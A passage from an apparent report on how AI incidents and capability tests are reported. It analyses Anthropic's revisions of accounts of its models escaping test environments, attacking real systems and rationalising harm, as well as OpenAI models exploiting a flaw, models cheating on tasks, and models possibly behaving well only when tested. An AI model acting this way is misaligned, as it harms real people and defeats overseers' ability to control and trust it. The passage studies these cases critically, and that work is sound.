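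OpenAI's models got out by exploiting a flaw, whereas Claude used a connection that people had left open. This difference is an important observation, and some coverage missed it. Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that Anthropic had said its models "broke out" of a supposedly isolated environment, but Anthropic had written that none of them deliberately tried to escape. Still, the open connection is only weakly reassuring, because it provides no evidence about what the same models would have done with a closed one.

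All four points in the list favour Anthropic. The comparison would have been less flattering if it had included that Anthropic's earliest known incidents had gone unnoticed since April. The April date is in the post, but not in the list.

The last point in the closing list is that Anthropic's most recent model, an internal research model, stopped when it realised that it was working in a real environment. This was one run of one model, and the other two models faced different tasks and clues, so nobody could tell from the three cases whether newer models behave better. Anthropic itself had warned a few paragraphs earlier that the incidents were isolated and not a controlled comparison, that it would need more testing, and that even this model had gone further than it wanted. The list omits those cautions and leads directly to a statement of "cautious optimism".

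### The revisions of August and September

Anthropic first changed its verdict on 31 August, when it attributed the incidents to two alignment issues as well as a failure of operational security. The alignment issues were motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic wrote that the models "may have" read the evidence in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. It also named unanswered questions, such as whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that their surroundings were real. This is close to the form required by the labelling procedure, with a tentative interpretation next to the questions that could overturn it.

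*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which Anthropic published on 9 September, gave the full account and disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July review had missed it because the AI agent running the search had overlooked a batch of connected runs. Anthropic came across that batch in August while collecting records for METR's investigation. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

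| Statement in the July post | Kind | After the September assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs | Observation | Stands, but the set was incomplete |
| There were three incidents, the earliest in April | Observation | Wrong: there were four, the earliest in January |
| The prompt ruled out internet access, and a connection was open | Observation | Stands |
| No model pursued a goal of its own | Interpretation | Stands, with more evidence |
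| The models attacked real systems because they believed them to be simulated | Interpretation | Anthropic withdrew it as too strong |
| Opus 4.7 went on because it took the real company to be part of the exercise | Interpretation | Mostly stands, with experiments behind it |
| The incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure | Interpretation | Anthropic replaced it with a finding of biased reasoning and recklessness, set off by a configuration error |
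| The newest model stopped by itself | Observation | Stands, but it may have been luck |

Anthropic also corrected the September assessment a day after publishing it. It changed the time the harmful package had stayed online from about 90 minutes to less than an hour, and the number of neighbouring systems the internal model had got into from several to one. Mistakes in observations are often easy to fix because somebody can go back to the log.

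Anthropic had to run experiments to revise its interpretations. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about belief "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and then tested what Mythos 5 did when the evidence changed. Researchers replayed the run from chosen points, after editing the text the model saw to make its surroundings look more real or more fake. When they added clues that the internet was real just before the model committed itself to publishing the package, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. If the model had been acting on a sincere belief that it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have changed its behaviour. Only an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by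 the route it had chosen.

The evidence for biased reasoning is a little less direct. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly labelled about 1% that way in its reasoning. Some of this gap may not be bias. The copies were asked directly what was real, while the original was not, and the original had reason to expect convincing fakes because its instructions described a simulation. But the model also became much less likely to admit possible harm after it committed to the plan, even as signs that the internet was real accumulated, which is harder to explain as sensible caution about fakes.

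Anthropic also used tools meant to read a model's internal state, and the results hinted at doubts that the model had not written down. Anthropic called these results inconclusive and offered another interpretation of one of them. A tool had described the model as "building a justification for continuing", but this may only have been a description of the text, which was an argument for continuing.

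For Opus 4.7, the experiments supported a version of the July explanation. The model went after the real company in about 69% of unedited replays and 67% of those with added proof that the company was real. A notice that the system was off limits cut this to about 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. So the model's behaviour seems to have depended on whether it had permission, though it hardly ever considered that question in its reasoning unless prompted. When researchers asked whether it was authorised, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had authorised it, it conceded every time that nobody had.

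The internal research model's decision to stop was the July post's best evidence of progress. When Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts, and Anthropic wrote that the original stop "may have been a lucky outcome". The model might still have usually stopped later. If each further ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time (1 − 0.945¹⁰) and within 500 actions about 94% of the time. If a model that continued once would nearly always continue again, it might never have stopped. Anthropic didn't know which was closer to the truth. However, the stopping rate fell to zero when researchers replaced the real company's name with an invented one, so the stop was not pure chance.

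It remains unclear whether newer models behave better in general. In simulated tests based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, which are both newer. Anthropic accurately headed this result "Newer models improve on Claude Mythos 5". But its chart also shows rates of only 21% and 22% for the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so the new models look no better than those two and perhaps worse. Newer models did do better in another set of simulated tasks, which a model could not finish without probing or crossing the boundary of its test environment. Mythos 5 attempted to cross in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The Mythos 5 figure also weakens July's contrast with OpenAI, though no released Claude model repeated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic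 warned that all these rates depend heavily on how it built the tests, and that a model is correct when it calls a simulated test a simulation.

Anthropic also ranked the severity of the incidents differently in July and September, but the two rankings are compatible because they used different criteria. In July it ranked them by damage, and wrote that the Opus 4.7 incident had the most serious impact because the model had reached several hundred rows of real data. In September it ranked them by how badly the model had behaved, and was most concerned about Mythos 5.

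Evidence from another test supports the move away from a mainly operational explanation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. The UK AI Security Institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so an accidentally open connection can't explain the behaviour. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, the institute found that the model often justified its actions by reasoning that real targets were simulated, and that it continued after repeatedly receiving information that the targets were real people with no part in the test. This is worse than Anthropic's September result, in which one explicit line was enough to stop the original plan.

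Claims about what a model believed are hard to get rid of, even after an author has withdrawn them. Anthropic wrote in September that Opus 4.6 had *stated* that it believed an outside system was part of the exercise. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* shortened this to a system "which it believed was part of the exercise". Anthropic still wrote that Opus 4.7 had attacked a system it "believed was real", although by then Anthropic had more evidence than the model's original reasoning.

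### How much speed excuses

Anthropic explained that its wish to disclose the incidents promptly had constrained its first analysis. It published seven days after the review began, and the replays and internal measurements took weeks more. The defence is somewhat persuasive, because waiting for them would have delayed other developers in checking their own tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, which appeared within days of the July post, lists what METR thought a proper investigation should find out. The list includes whether an agent would have done something worse under different circumstances, which nobody can answer by reading logs for a week.

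Speed explains why the experiments were missing and probably why the search was incomplete, but it doesn't explain the wording. Writing "the model wrote that it was in a simulation" takes no longer than writing "the model believed that it was in a simulation". Anthropic already knew in July that Opus 4.7 had called its target real and carried on, and it could have left open whether the failure was operational or one of alignment, as it partly did a month later. Prompt disclosure also didn't require a comparison with a competitor. A report written in a hurry can list the observations, the steps taken and the open questions, and leave the conclusions for later.

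The July post carried a notice that it reflected Anthropic's current understanding and might change. This was useful, but it applied equally to the number of runs and to claims about what the models believed, which were much more likely to need revision. A confidence level on each interpretation would have shown readers where to expect changes. The September assessment handles this much better. It lists the limits of each method, identifies the ones its authors trust most, and mentions that they sometimes disagreed. Most of it is observation or clearly hedged interpretation, apart from a few sentences recommending a slower pace of AI development.

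### Whether any fact is free of values

Some philosophers of science would object that these labels can't fully separate fact from judgment, because values affect even statements that look purely factual. Richard Rudner made the classic argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim *inductive risk*.

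Counting incidents involves the same decision. Suppose the company with the room-booking agent uses software to estimate the probability that the agent entered the live calendar in each of its 400 runs. If the company thinks missing a real case is 99 times as bad as raising a false alarm, it should count every run with a probability above 1%. If it thinks missing one is only 9 times as bad, it should count only runs above 10%. The same evidence would then make a run with a probability of 5% an incident under the first threshold but not the second.

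Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, without accepting or rejecting it, and let other people decide what to do about it. This also suits readers better, because they face different stakes. A hospital that lets the agent handle patients' appointments and a club that uses it to book tennis courts have no reason to use the same threshold. In the example, the company would publish the 400 probabilities, or at least the counts at both 1% and 10%.

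Rudner had foreseen this answer and argued that a scientist who reports a probability has also accepted the hypothesis that the probability is right. Jeffrey thought that having a degree of confidence was different from accepting a claim about that confidence. He may be right about the logic, but somebody still has to decide whether the software producing the probabilities is good enough to use. Anthropic faced this problem in September. It relied on AI graders to classify its models' writing and couldn't check every grade by hand, so it advised readers to trust comparisons between conditions more than the absolute rates.

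Heather Douglas took Rudner's point further in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), arguing that scientists run inductive risks well before they reach a conclusion, when they choose a method or classify their data. One of her examples is a study of rats exposed to the toxic chemical dioxin. Over the years, different pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver and disagreed about which showed cancer. A pathologist who counts the doubtful slides as cancer will miss fewer dangers but raise more false alarms. These decisions affect the data before anyone calculates a probability.

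Douglas is right that no label can remove these value judgments, but they matter more when there is more doubt. If a log records a successful login to the live calendar, the probability that it happened is close to 100%, and companies with thresholds of 1% and 10% will both count it. Anthropic's claim that its search of 481 million transcripts found no other incidents "of similar or worse severity" depends much more on judgment. It rests on what the first stage flagged, how well Claude judged the remainder, and what someone considered similar severity. An author can reduce the problem by publishing the counting rule and a few borderline cases.

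Douglas argues that values can help decide how much evidence is enough, but can't take the place of evidence. In July, Anthropic could legitimately have demanded strong evidence before calling its model misaligned, on the grounds that a false alarm would do harm, but it could not legitimately have called the incidents operational because that was better for business. Outsiders can't tell from the verdict alone whether either happened. If they also have the evidence, the level of confidence and the rival explanation, they don't need to know, because they can apply their own standard. A reader who did this in July would have accepted "Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation", set aside "Mythos 5 believed it", and would have had little to correct in September.

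## Reporting capability tests

A *capability test* measures what an AI system can do. Unlike incidents, these tests are planned. Testers choose the date, tasks and scoring, so they can also decide how to report the result before they know what it is. This makes it much harder to choose a flattering or frightening version afterwards.

### From plan to summary

Before testing, the testers write down which tests they will run, what the main result of each will be and what score they would treat as dangerous. They also promise to publish all the results. The company with the room-booking agent could write: "We will run the agent 400 times on the practice calendar. The main result is the share of runs in which it logs in to anything else. We will publish that share, and we will postpone the release if it is above 0.5%." If the agent logs in to the live calendar in 3 of 400 runs, or 0.75%, the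 company has to postpone. Without the plan, its managers might have felt afterwards that 1% had always been the sensible limit, or that the main result was how often the agent booked the right room.

Authors sometimes have good reasons to change a plan, and then they should publish the old version too. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described a trial in which trained biologists used the model to write a protocol for reconstructing a virus. Graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. In earlier rounds, Anthropic had registered an average below 4.5 as an important warning sign. After consulting experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, which makes the warning harder to trigger. The biologists using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, above both thresholds, and Anthropic published both. An average of 3 would have triggered the warning under the old threshold but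 not the new one, and readers would have needed a much better explanation for the change.

During testing, somebody logs every run, including the ones that crash, and this log supplies the denominator for the reported score. In the same system card, Anthropic described a set of 15 web-hacking challenges and reported that the model had solved "13 out of 13", without explaining there what happened to the other two. They may have been broken, but if the model failed them, the score would be 87%, not 100%. One sentence explaining the exclusions would have been enough to resolve this.

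Each published score should come with the model version, harness, budget, number of attempts and human baseline behind it.

The *version* matters because one model name can cover many saved copies, with or without safeguards. A model that refuses to answer can score the same as one that doesn't know the answer. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues warned in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) that publishing only results with safeguards on can make a model look less dangerous than it would be once somebody bypasses the safeguards.

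Comparisons between model versions need the same care. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and Astra 0% of the time. OpenAI didn't say in that comparison whether Astra also ran without safeguards, or how many cases there were. If only Astra had its safeguards on, they may account for some of the improvement.

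The *harness* can affect a test result as much as the model does. One of Anthropic's tests asks a model to speed up a piece of machine-learning code. Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speedup represents about 8 hours of expert work and a 300-fold speedup about 40. Opus 4.6's best speedup was 190-fold with the standard harness, but it reached 427-fold with an experimental one. Anthropic published both figures and concluded that its tools were partly limiting the model's performance. Publishing only the 190-fold figure would have suggested that the model could do slightly less than a day of expert work, although it did the equivalent of more than a week's work with the experimental harness.

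The *budget* is the time, money or text a model may use, and the *number of attempts* can change a score greatly. A model that succeeds on 10% of its tries has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in 5 tries and a 96% chance in 30. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic scored hacking challenges over 30 attempts, a virology task by the best of 5, and a programming test by the average of 10. All three methods can be reasonable, but readers can't compare the scores with each other. A hacker can often try 30 times and see which attempt worked, whereas a customer who asks for one contract needs it to be right.

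A report that gives a human baseline should include who the people were and what they had to work with. In the virology protocol trial, the group using Opus 4.6 scored 0.52 on average, and an earlier group using Opus 4.5 scored 0.61. The scores alone make the newer model look worse, but Anthropic also reported that the Opus 4.6 group had three days and the earlier group had four.

A test score needs a range of uncertainty. Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 of 45 hard programming problems, and Anthropic's threshold was 22.5. If those 45 stand for all problems of similar difficulty, the 95% range around the score of 47% could be as wide as 33% to 62%, with the threshold near the middle. A report could accurately describe this result as either "below the threshold" or "too close to tell". A score of zero also needs a range. If a model oversteps in 0 of 50 cases, its true rate could still be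 almost 6%, compared with 0.3% for 0 of 1,000. These ranges cover only chance variation, so an author who suspects a weak harness or an unrealistic task has to say so in words.

The summary should be written last, and someone other than its author should check every sentence against the tables. Summaries tend to be worded more firmly than the text they summarize. In the body of its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was "not at (or very close to)" fully automating research in key fields, and that it was still far from automating all of Anthropic's own AI research, though this was getting harder to demonstrate. The summary kept the word "far" but left out the growing difficulty of demonstrating it. Numbers can also change between documents. A score of 0.6124 in the system card became 0.613 in the Risk Report, which is harmless, but the same error in a score just under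 a threshold might not be.

### Tests that steer training

While training a model, developers run the same tests on a series of saved copies, or *snapshots*, and use the results to decide what to train next and which snapshot to release. This is a good use of tests because it helps developers fix the faults they find. But the final score is no longer independent evidence about the model, because the developer would have kept training if the score had been bad.

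Suppose the room-booking company tests each snapshot in 20 scenarios and releases the first one that behaves well in all of them. Suppose also that the training achieves nothing, so every snapshot oversteps in 10% of situations, though not in the same ones. Any single snapshot has a 12% chance of passing (0.9²⁰), but with 20 snapshots, the chance that at least one passes is about 93%. The company can truthfully write that its agent passed every check, although the agent is no safer than the snapshots that failed. In a fresh set of 20 scenarios, the agent would have an 88% chance of overstepping at least once.

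If the company trains the agent on the scenarios themselves, the score is even less informative. The agent may learn them as special cases and keep overstepping in other situations. A capable model might also learn to recognise tests and behave well only during them.

The same thing happens with scores that developers want to be high. McCaslin and colleagues mention companies that tested several variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks.

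Developers can answer that their testers invent new attacks for each snapshot instead of repeating a fixed list. This helps, because the model can't memorise attacks that don't exist yet. But if a developer trains the model until the testers stop finding faults, it may still have faults that those testers can't find.

A better protection is a *held-out* test, whose results play no part in training or in the choice of snapshot. If the model fails and the developer retrains it in response, the test has influenced training, so the developer needs a new held-out test for the retrained model. Developers can avoid using up their tests too quickly by running some daily, some monthly and a few only at the end.

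A report should state, for each test, how often the developer ran it during training and whether the results influenced the model. This matters a great deal for OpenAI's figure of 0%, which comes from a test OpenAI built after its agents broke into Hugging Face. If OpenAI also trained Astra on similar tasks, the figure shows that it fixed a known fault in known situations. The figure is much better evidence about new situations if OpenAI kept the test separate from training.

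A failed test is informative whether or not the developer was training the model to pass it. If the model misbehaves despite that training, this is strong evidence of a problem.

### What the reporting standards require

Several groups of researchers have turned advice like this into checklists. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies to write STREAM, a six-part standard for reporting benchmark tests of AI models on knowledge of chemical and biological weapons.

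| Part | What the report should contain |
|---|---|
| Threat | The danger the test is about, the score that would rule it in or out, and a sample question with an answer |
| Test and grading | The number and type of questions, how the authors wrote and checked the grading rules, and who or what did the grading |
| Getting the best from the model | The exact version, the safeguards in force, and the methods testers used to draw out its full ability |
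| Performance | Averages or maximums, uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | Who the human participants were, how they did and how their test differed, or else why there were none and what replaces them |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would prove it wrong, whether the authors fixed that in advance, forecasts, time spent on interpretation before release, and notable disagreements |

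Some of these details could help someone build a weapon. STREAM lets developers withhold those details from the public if they show them to an independent body and publish that body's statement.

STREAM grades the quality of the reporting, not of the test, so a clearly described but useless test could get full marks. It also covers only the tests that appear in the report and doesn't require a list of every test the developer ran. A developer could follow it perfectly and still leave out a test, so a commitment to publish every test has to be made separately.

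*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a shorter form for any general-purpose model, based on a review of 68 papers. The form lists the languages and kinds of input tested, and gives a benchmark, metric, score and prompting method for each ability. It has separate spaces for safety tests and outside assessments. Under the proposal, developers would put the completed form wherever people get the model, and name a team to answer challenges to it.

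Dhar and colleagues filled in cards for three models using information the developers had published. The card for Qwen3-4B-Base lists scores on 11 ability tests but gives no metric for six of them. It has no safety results and no outside assessment. Qwen3-4B-Base is a base model, which has not yet been trained to act as an assistant, so the missing safety results are less surprising than the missing metrics. The card for OLMo-2-1124-7B-Instruct gives a safety score of 80.6 without a metric, so readers can't tell what the score measures. Three cards are too few to show how common such gaps are.

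*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger project with a confusingly similar name. Its software collects published scores and fills in as much of each card as it can. The cards flag missing settings, thin documentation, scores reported only by the developer, and scores that shouldn't be compared. The researchers ran the software on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

- In 96.5% of entries, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing.
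- The median benchmark had 10.7% of its documentation filled in.
- For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported a score.
- Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the settings and developers none.

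These figures probably make developers look worse than they are. The software reads public databases and catalogues, so a setting that a developer gives on page 140 of a system card may count as missing. The figures also cover thousands of models, and governments worry about only a few of them. But someone who wants to compare two scores will usually start from the same databases and find the same gaps. The fourth figure is the most troubling, because it suggests that the missing details often change the result.

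The paper's own abstract mentions 10 interviews and 101,843 results, while its body has 12 interviews and 101,955 results. The discrepancy doesn't affect the paper's argument, but it shows how easily a summary can differ from the work it describes, even when specialists in reporting write it.

### Sixteen people and one question

The most important evidence in Anthropic's February 2026 case on automated research was a staff survey, which none of these standards would have fully covered. Anthropic wanted to know whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Its automated tests could no longer rule this out, because the model had passed or nearly passed most of them. So Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months, given better tools. It had not set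 a score in advance that would have ruled the ability out.

Five of the 16 participants first gave an answer other than the lowest. Anthropic asked those five to clarify. It then wrote in the Risk Report, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which drew on unpublished material from Anthropic, shows that one of the five had never directly answered the question, a fact this line left out. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no.

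| Answer | At first | After the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months (under 50%) | 11 | 15 |
| Likely with better tools | 3 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 |

METR proposed a more accurate version, which said that one participant "did not directly answer the question" and that the other fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%. METR (2026) rated the miscount a significant issue in the summary of its original review, but dropped the point from an updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

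A larger problem, also visible in METR's wording, is that the lowest answer on the form, "unlikely", covered every probability below 50%. If all 16 people had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a junior researcher within three months, they would all have ticked "unlikely", nobody would have needed a follow-up message, and Anthropic could have published exactly the same line. The same would be true if they had all put the chance at one in a thousand. Anthropic was using the survey to help show that the risk was very low, which estimates of one in a thousand would support and estimates of 40% would not. METR recommended adding an option for "under 1%" or letting people write in any percentage.

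Anthropic sent follow-up messages only to the five people whose answers pointed towards danger, because several of them had contradicted themselves. For example, some thought the model unlikely to manage week-long tasks even with human help. But if the question was confusing enough for five people to misread it, some of the other eleven may have misread it too. METR also worried that people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It found no sign of strong pressure here, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

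The form also suggested a low answer, because the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this might have nudged respondents but treated it as a minor problem, like the small number of respondents. It was more concerned that people are poor judges of how AI affects their own work, as it had found in its experiments with programmers.

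Anthropic deserves some credit for its system card, which gives the first answers of all 16 people and describes the follow-up, so readers could see that the agreement came late. Anthropic also admits in the card that the case for ruling the ability out was "more tenuous than for any previous model". But the card summarizes the result as "0 of 16 participants" on the page before the first answers, and the Risk Report gives only the summary version. Nobody outside Anthropic could have learned from either document that one answer was missing.

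METR eventually agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but because its own tests and several months of public use had produced no credible sign that Opus 4.6 could automate research in a dangerous field. On Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. The correct conclusion doesn't make that evidence sufficient, and similar evidence might lead to a wrong conclusion about the next model.

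METR also objected that AI could speed up research dramatically without fully replacing anybody. For instance, it could run every experiment while people chose the direction. No survey answer could have resolved this objection. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, a later model, Anthropic used a threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration", which comes closer to addressing that concern.

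The Risk Report could have reported the survey fairly with only a few more lines: "Of 16 staff, 11 first answered that this was unlikely, 3 that it was likely and 2 that it was already possible. We contacted the last five, of whom four then chose 'under 50%' and one did not answer directly. Because 'under 50%' was the lowest option, the survey cannot show that the chance is very low."

### Nine true headlines

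An accurate set of results can usually support several headlines. The table lists three headlines for each of three results: GPT-6 Astra's scores on a puzzle benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on long tasks, and the outcome of a laboratory trial with beginners.

| Result | Alarming | Reassuring | Fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | "AI scores 99.9% on test of the gap between machines and humans" | "OpenAI's new model loses over a third of the marks on puzzles people can solve" | "Astra scores 62.7% with the standard harness, 99.9% with one using OpenAI's own features" |
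| GPT-5.6 Sol on long tasks | "Estimate puts AI's reach at over 270 hours of human work" | "AI fails half the time on 11-hour tasks, by strict scoring" | "Estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol run from 11 to over 270 hours, depending on how testers score cheating" |
| Beginners in a laboratory | "AI makes beginners 1.4 times as likely to succeed at virus lab tasks, researchers estimate" | "Beginners with AI finish lab work less often than those without" | "Trial finds no clear benefit from 2025 AI for lab beginners, but can't rule one out" |

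ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, in which a player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, describes testing Astra with two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% with a harness that uses features OpenAI designed for Astra, which preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations.

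Both figures are valid, but for different purposes. Readers need the standard harness score to compare models from different companies, and the score from OpenAI's setup to find out what Astra can do for a customer or a criminal who has OpenAI's features. The choice of harness also affected the score more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's setup, far above its best score in the standard one.

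TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% mixed two test setups. Astra's score came from OpenAI's harness and Sol's from the standard one. TNW admitted that its own launch story had made the same mistake. With the standard harness for both, Astra's score was about eight times Sol's, which is still a large improvement, but the mixed comparison makes it almost thirteen times. The information needed to avoid the error was already public in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, which described how much the same two features helped Sol.

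A fair headline was possible on launch day. Buntz (2026) reported both results in the headline of an article for the magazine Research & Development World, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

Writers can also choose which human cost to compare AI with. ARC Prize paid its human players the equivalent of $12.78 per game attempted, and calculated that the electricity to power a brain for that long would cost about 0.067 cents. The first figure is about 19,000 times the second, so the choice of baseline can make AI look cheap or expensive next to a person.

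The second result comes from METR (2026), which evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Its estimates for Sol were 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated.

The way testers score cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model tries 100 tasks of the same length, solves 40 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% (40 of 70) if the testers throw out the cheated runs, and 70% if they count those runs as successes. Tasks of this length are beyond the model's horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two.

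The headline about Sol is less reassuring than it sounds, because the low horizon behind it results from frequent cheating. The three estimates could not be so far apart otherwise. A report should give the share of cheated runs as a separate finding, alongside all three estimates and the rule behind each.

In the third case, researchers randomly divided 153 beginners into a group with AI models and a group with only the internet, and set them laboratory tasks of the kind needed to produce a virus. The main outcome was completing the core set of tasks, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group did, a difference of about one person. The reassuring headline is accurate about what happened, but it suggests that AI hindered the beginners, which the trial can't show.

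The alarming headline comes from an estimate the researchers made after seeing the results. They pooled the separate tasks, on which more people had succeeded, and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from roughly 0.7, which would mean that AI help made success less likely, to 2.6. Pooling was a sensible way to get more out of the data, but the estimate deserves less weight than the result for the outcome they had chosen beforehand.

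The trial had little chance of detecting a benefit of that size in its main outcome. A trial would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to about 9.2%, or 1.4 times as much. "No significant difference" here means that the result was inconclusive, and a fair headline has to make that clear to people who have never heard of statistical significance. The headline also has to include the age of the models, which dated from mid-2025 and were out of date by the time the results came out in 2026.

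## Reporting incidents

Unlike tests, incidents are unplanned, so whoever writes the report already knows the outcome when choosing what to include, and the writer is often the organisation at fault. But an organisation can decide the form of its incident reports in advance, and a fixed form makes awkward facts harder to leave out.

### The parts of an incident account

A sound account of an incident has eight parts, and the author makes a choice in each. The company with the room-booking agent would face all eight choices when describing the three runs in which the agent logged in to the live calendar.

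A report's *scope and dates* can make the same events look like an accident or a pattern. The company could cover only the three runs, or it could start two weeks earlier, when the agent first opened the settings file but did nothing with the password. Either is acceptable if the company states its rule for choosing which runs to include, such as "every run since 1 March in which the agent opened a file outside its own folder".

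The timeline should include what staff knew and did. If an engineer saw the first login on 9 March and thought it was a colleague's, the timeline should record that beside the login. The agent's actions are in the logs, but the engineer's mistake is easy to leave out because it may exist only in her memory.

To judge the safeguards, readers need to know who detected the incident. The company's monitoring may have raised an alert, or an office manager may have complained that a stranger had taken the boardroom. If both happened, the company should give both dates, because "Our monitoring detected the logins" would be true even if the alert came a week after the complaint.

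The company's own logs are a poor source for *effects on others*. They record three bookings, but not that one of them forced a job interview to be held in a corridor. The company has to ask the people concerned, and its report should distinguish between "there was no harm", "we found no harm" and "we have not asked".

Authors can easily shift blame when they describe *contributing causes*. Here a tester left the password in the file, the agent used it without being told to, and no alarm stopped the agent. An author could blame the tester alone by writing "caused by a configuration error", or the agent alone by writing "caused by the model". It is better to list all the causes and state, for each, whether the incident would have happened without it.

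*Severity* needs two entries, one for the harm done and one for the harm that could have followed, both rated on a scale chosen beforehand. For example, if an AI agent uses a password to cancel three bookings, the harm done is trivial, but the same password might also have given it access to the payroll.

The last two parts are *what is unknown* and *dated corrections*. The first should ideally include a date by which the company expects to know the answer. A correction should leave the old wording visible so that people who relied on it can see what changed.

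### Control incidents, cybersecurity incidents and near misses

On 16 October 2026, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. The practices cover preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies ask organisations to meet any legal duty to report, to share details of incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA, and to tell the public "where appropriate" and as early as feasible. Those two qualifications largely let the developer decide when to publish.

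The definitions may affect public accounts more than the practices do. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets them out:

- In a *control incident*, one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed. These actions compromise the rules, controls or security measures that the operator uses to limit the task or keep people in charge. The rules can be explicit or implicit.
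- A *near miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.
- In a *cybersecurity incident*, an older category with a definition in US law, a computer system or its information is the target. In a control incident, the AI system is the source.

One event can be both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to act, so small changes to the room-booking case would change its category.

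| What happens in the test | How the definitions apply |
|---|---|
| The agent finds the password and uses it unprompted | Control incident, if the action is "significant" |
| An outsider hides an order to use the password in an email, and the agent obeys | No control incident, because an adversary instructed the agent, but probably a cybersecurity incident |
| A tester tells the agent by mistake to use the live calendar | No control incident, because the operator instructed it |
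| The agent tries the password, which has expired | Near miss, or a control incident if the attempt itself broke a rule |

Authors still have to decide what is "significant" and what an "implicit" rule forbids. But the agencies' examples of possible control incidents include an agent exploiting a weakness introduced by human error, so a developer can't exclude an event from the category by showing that an employee's mistake created the weakness.

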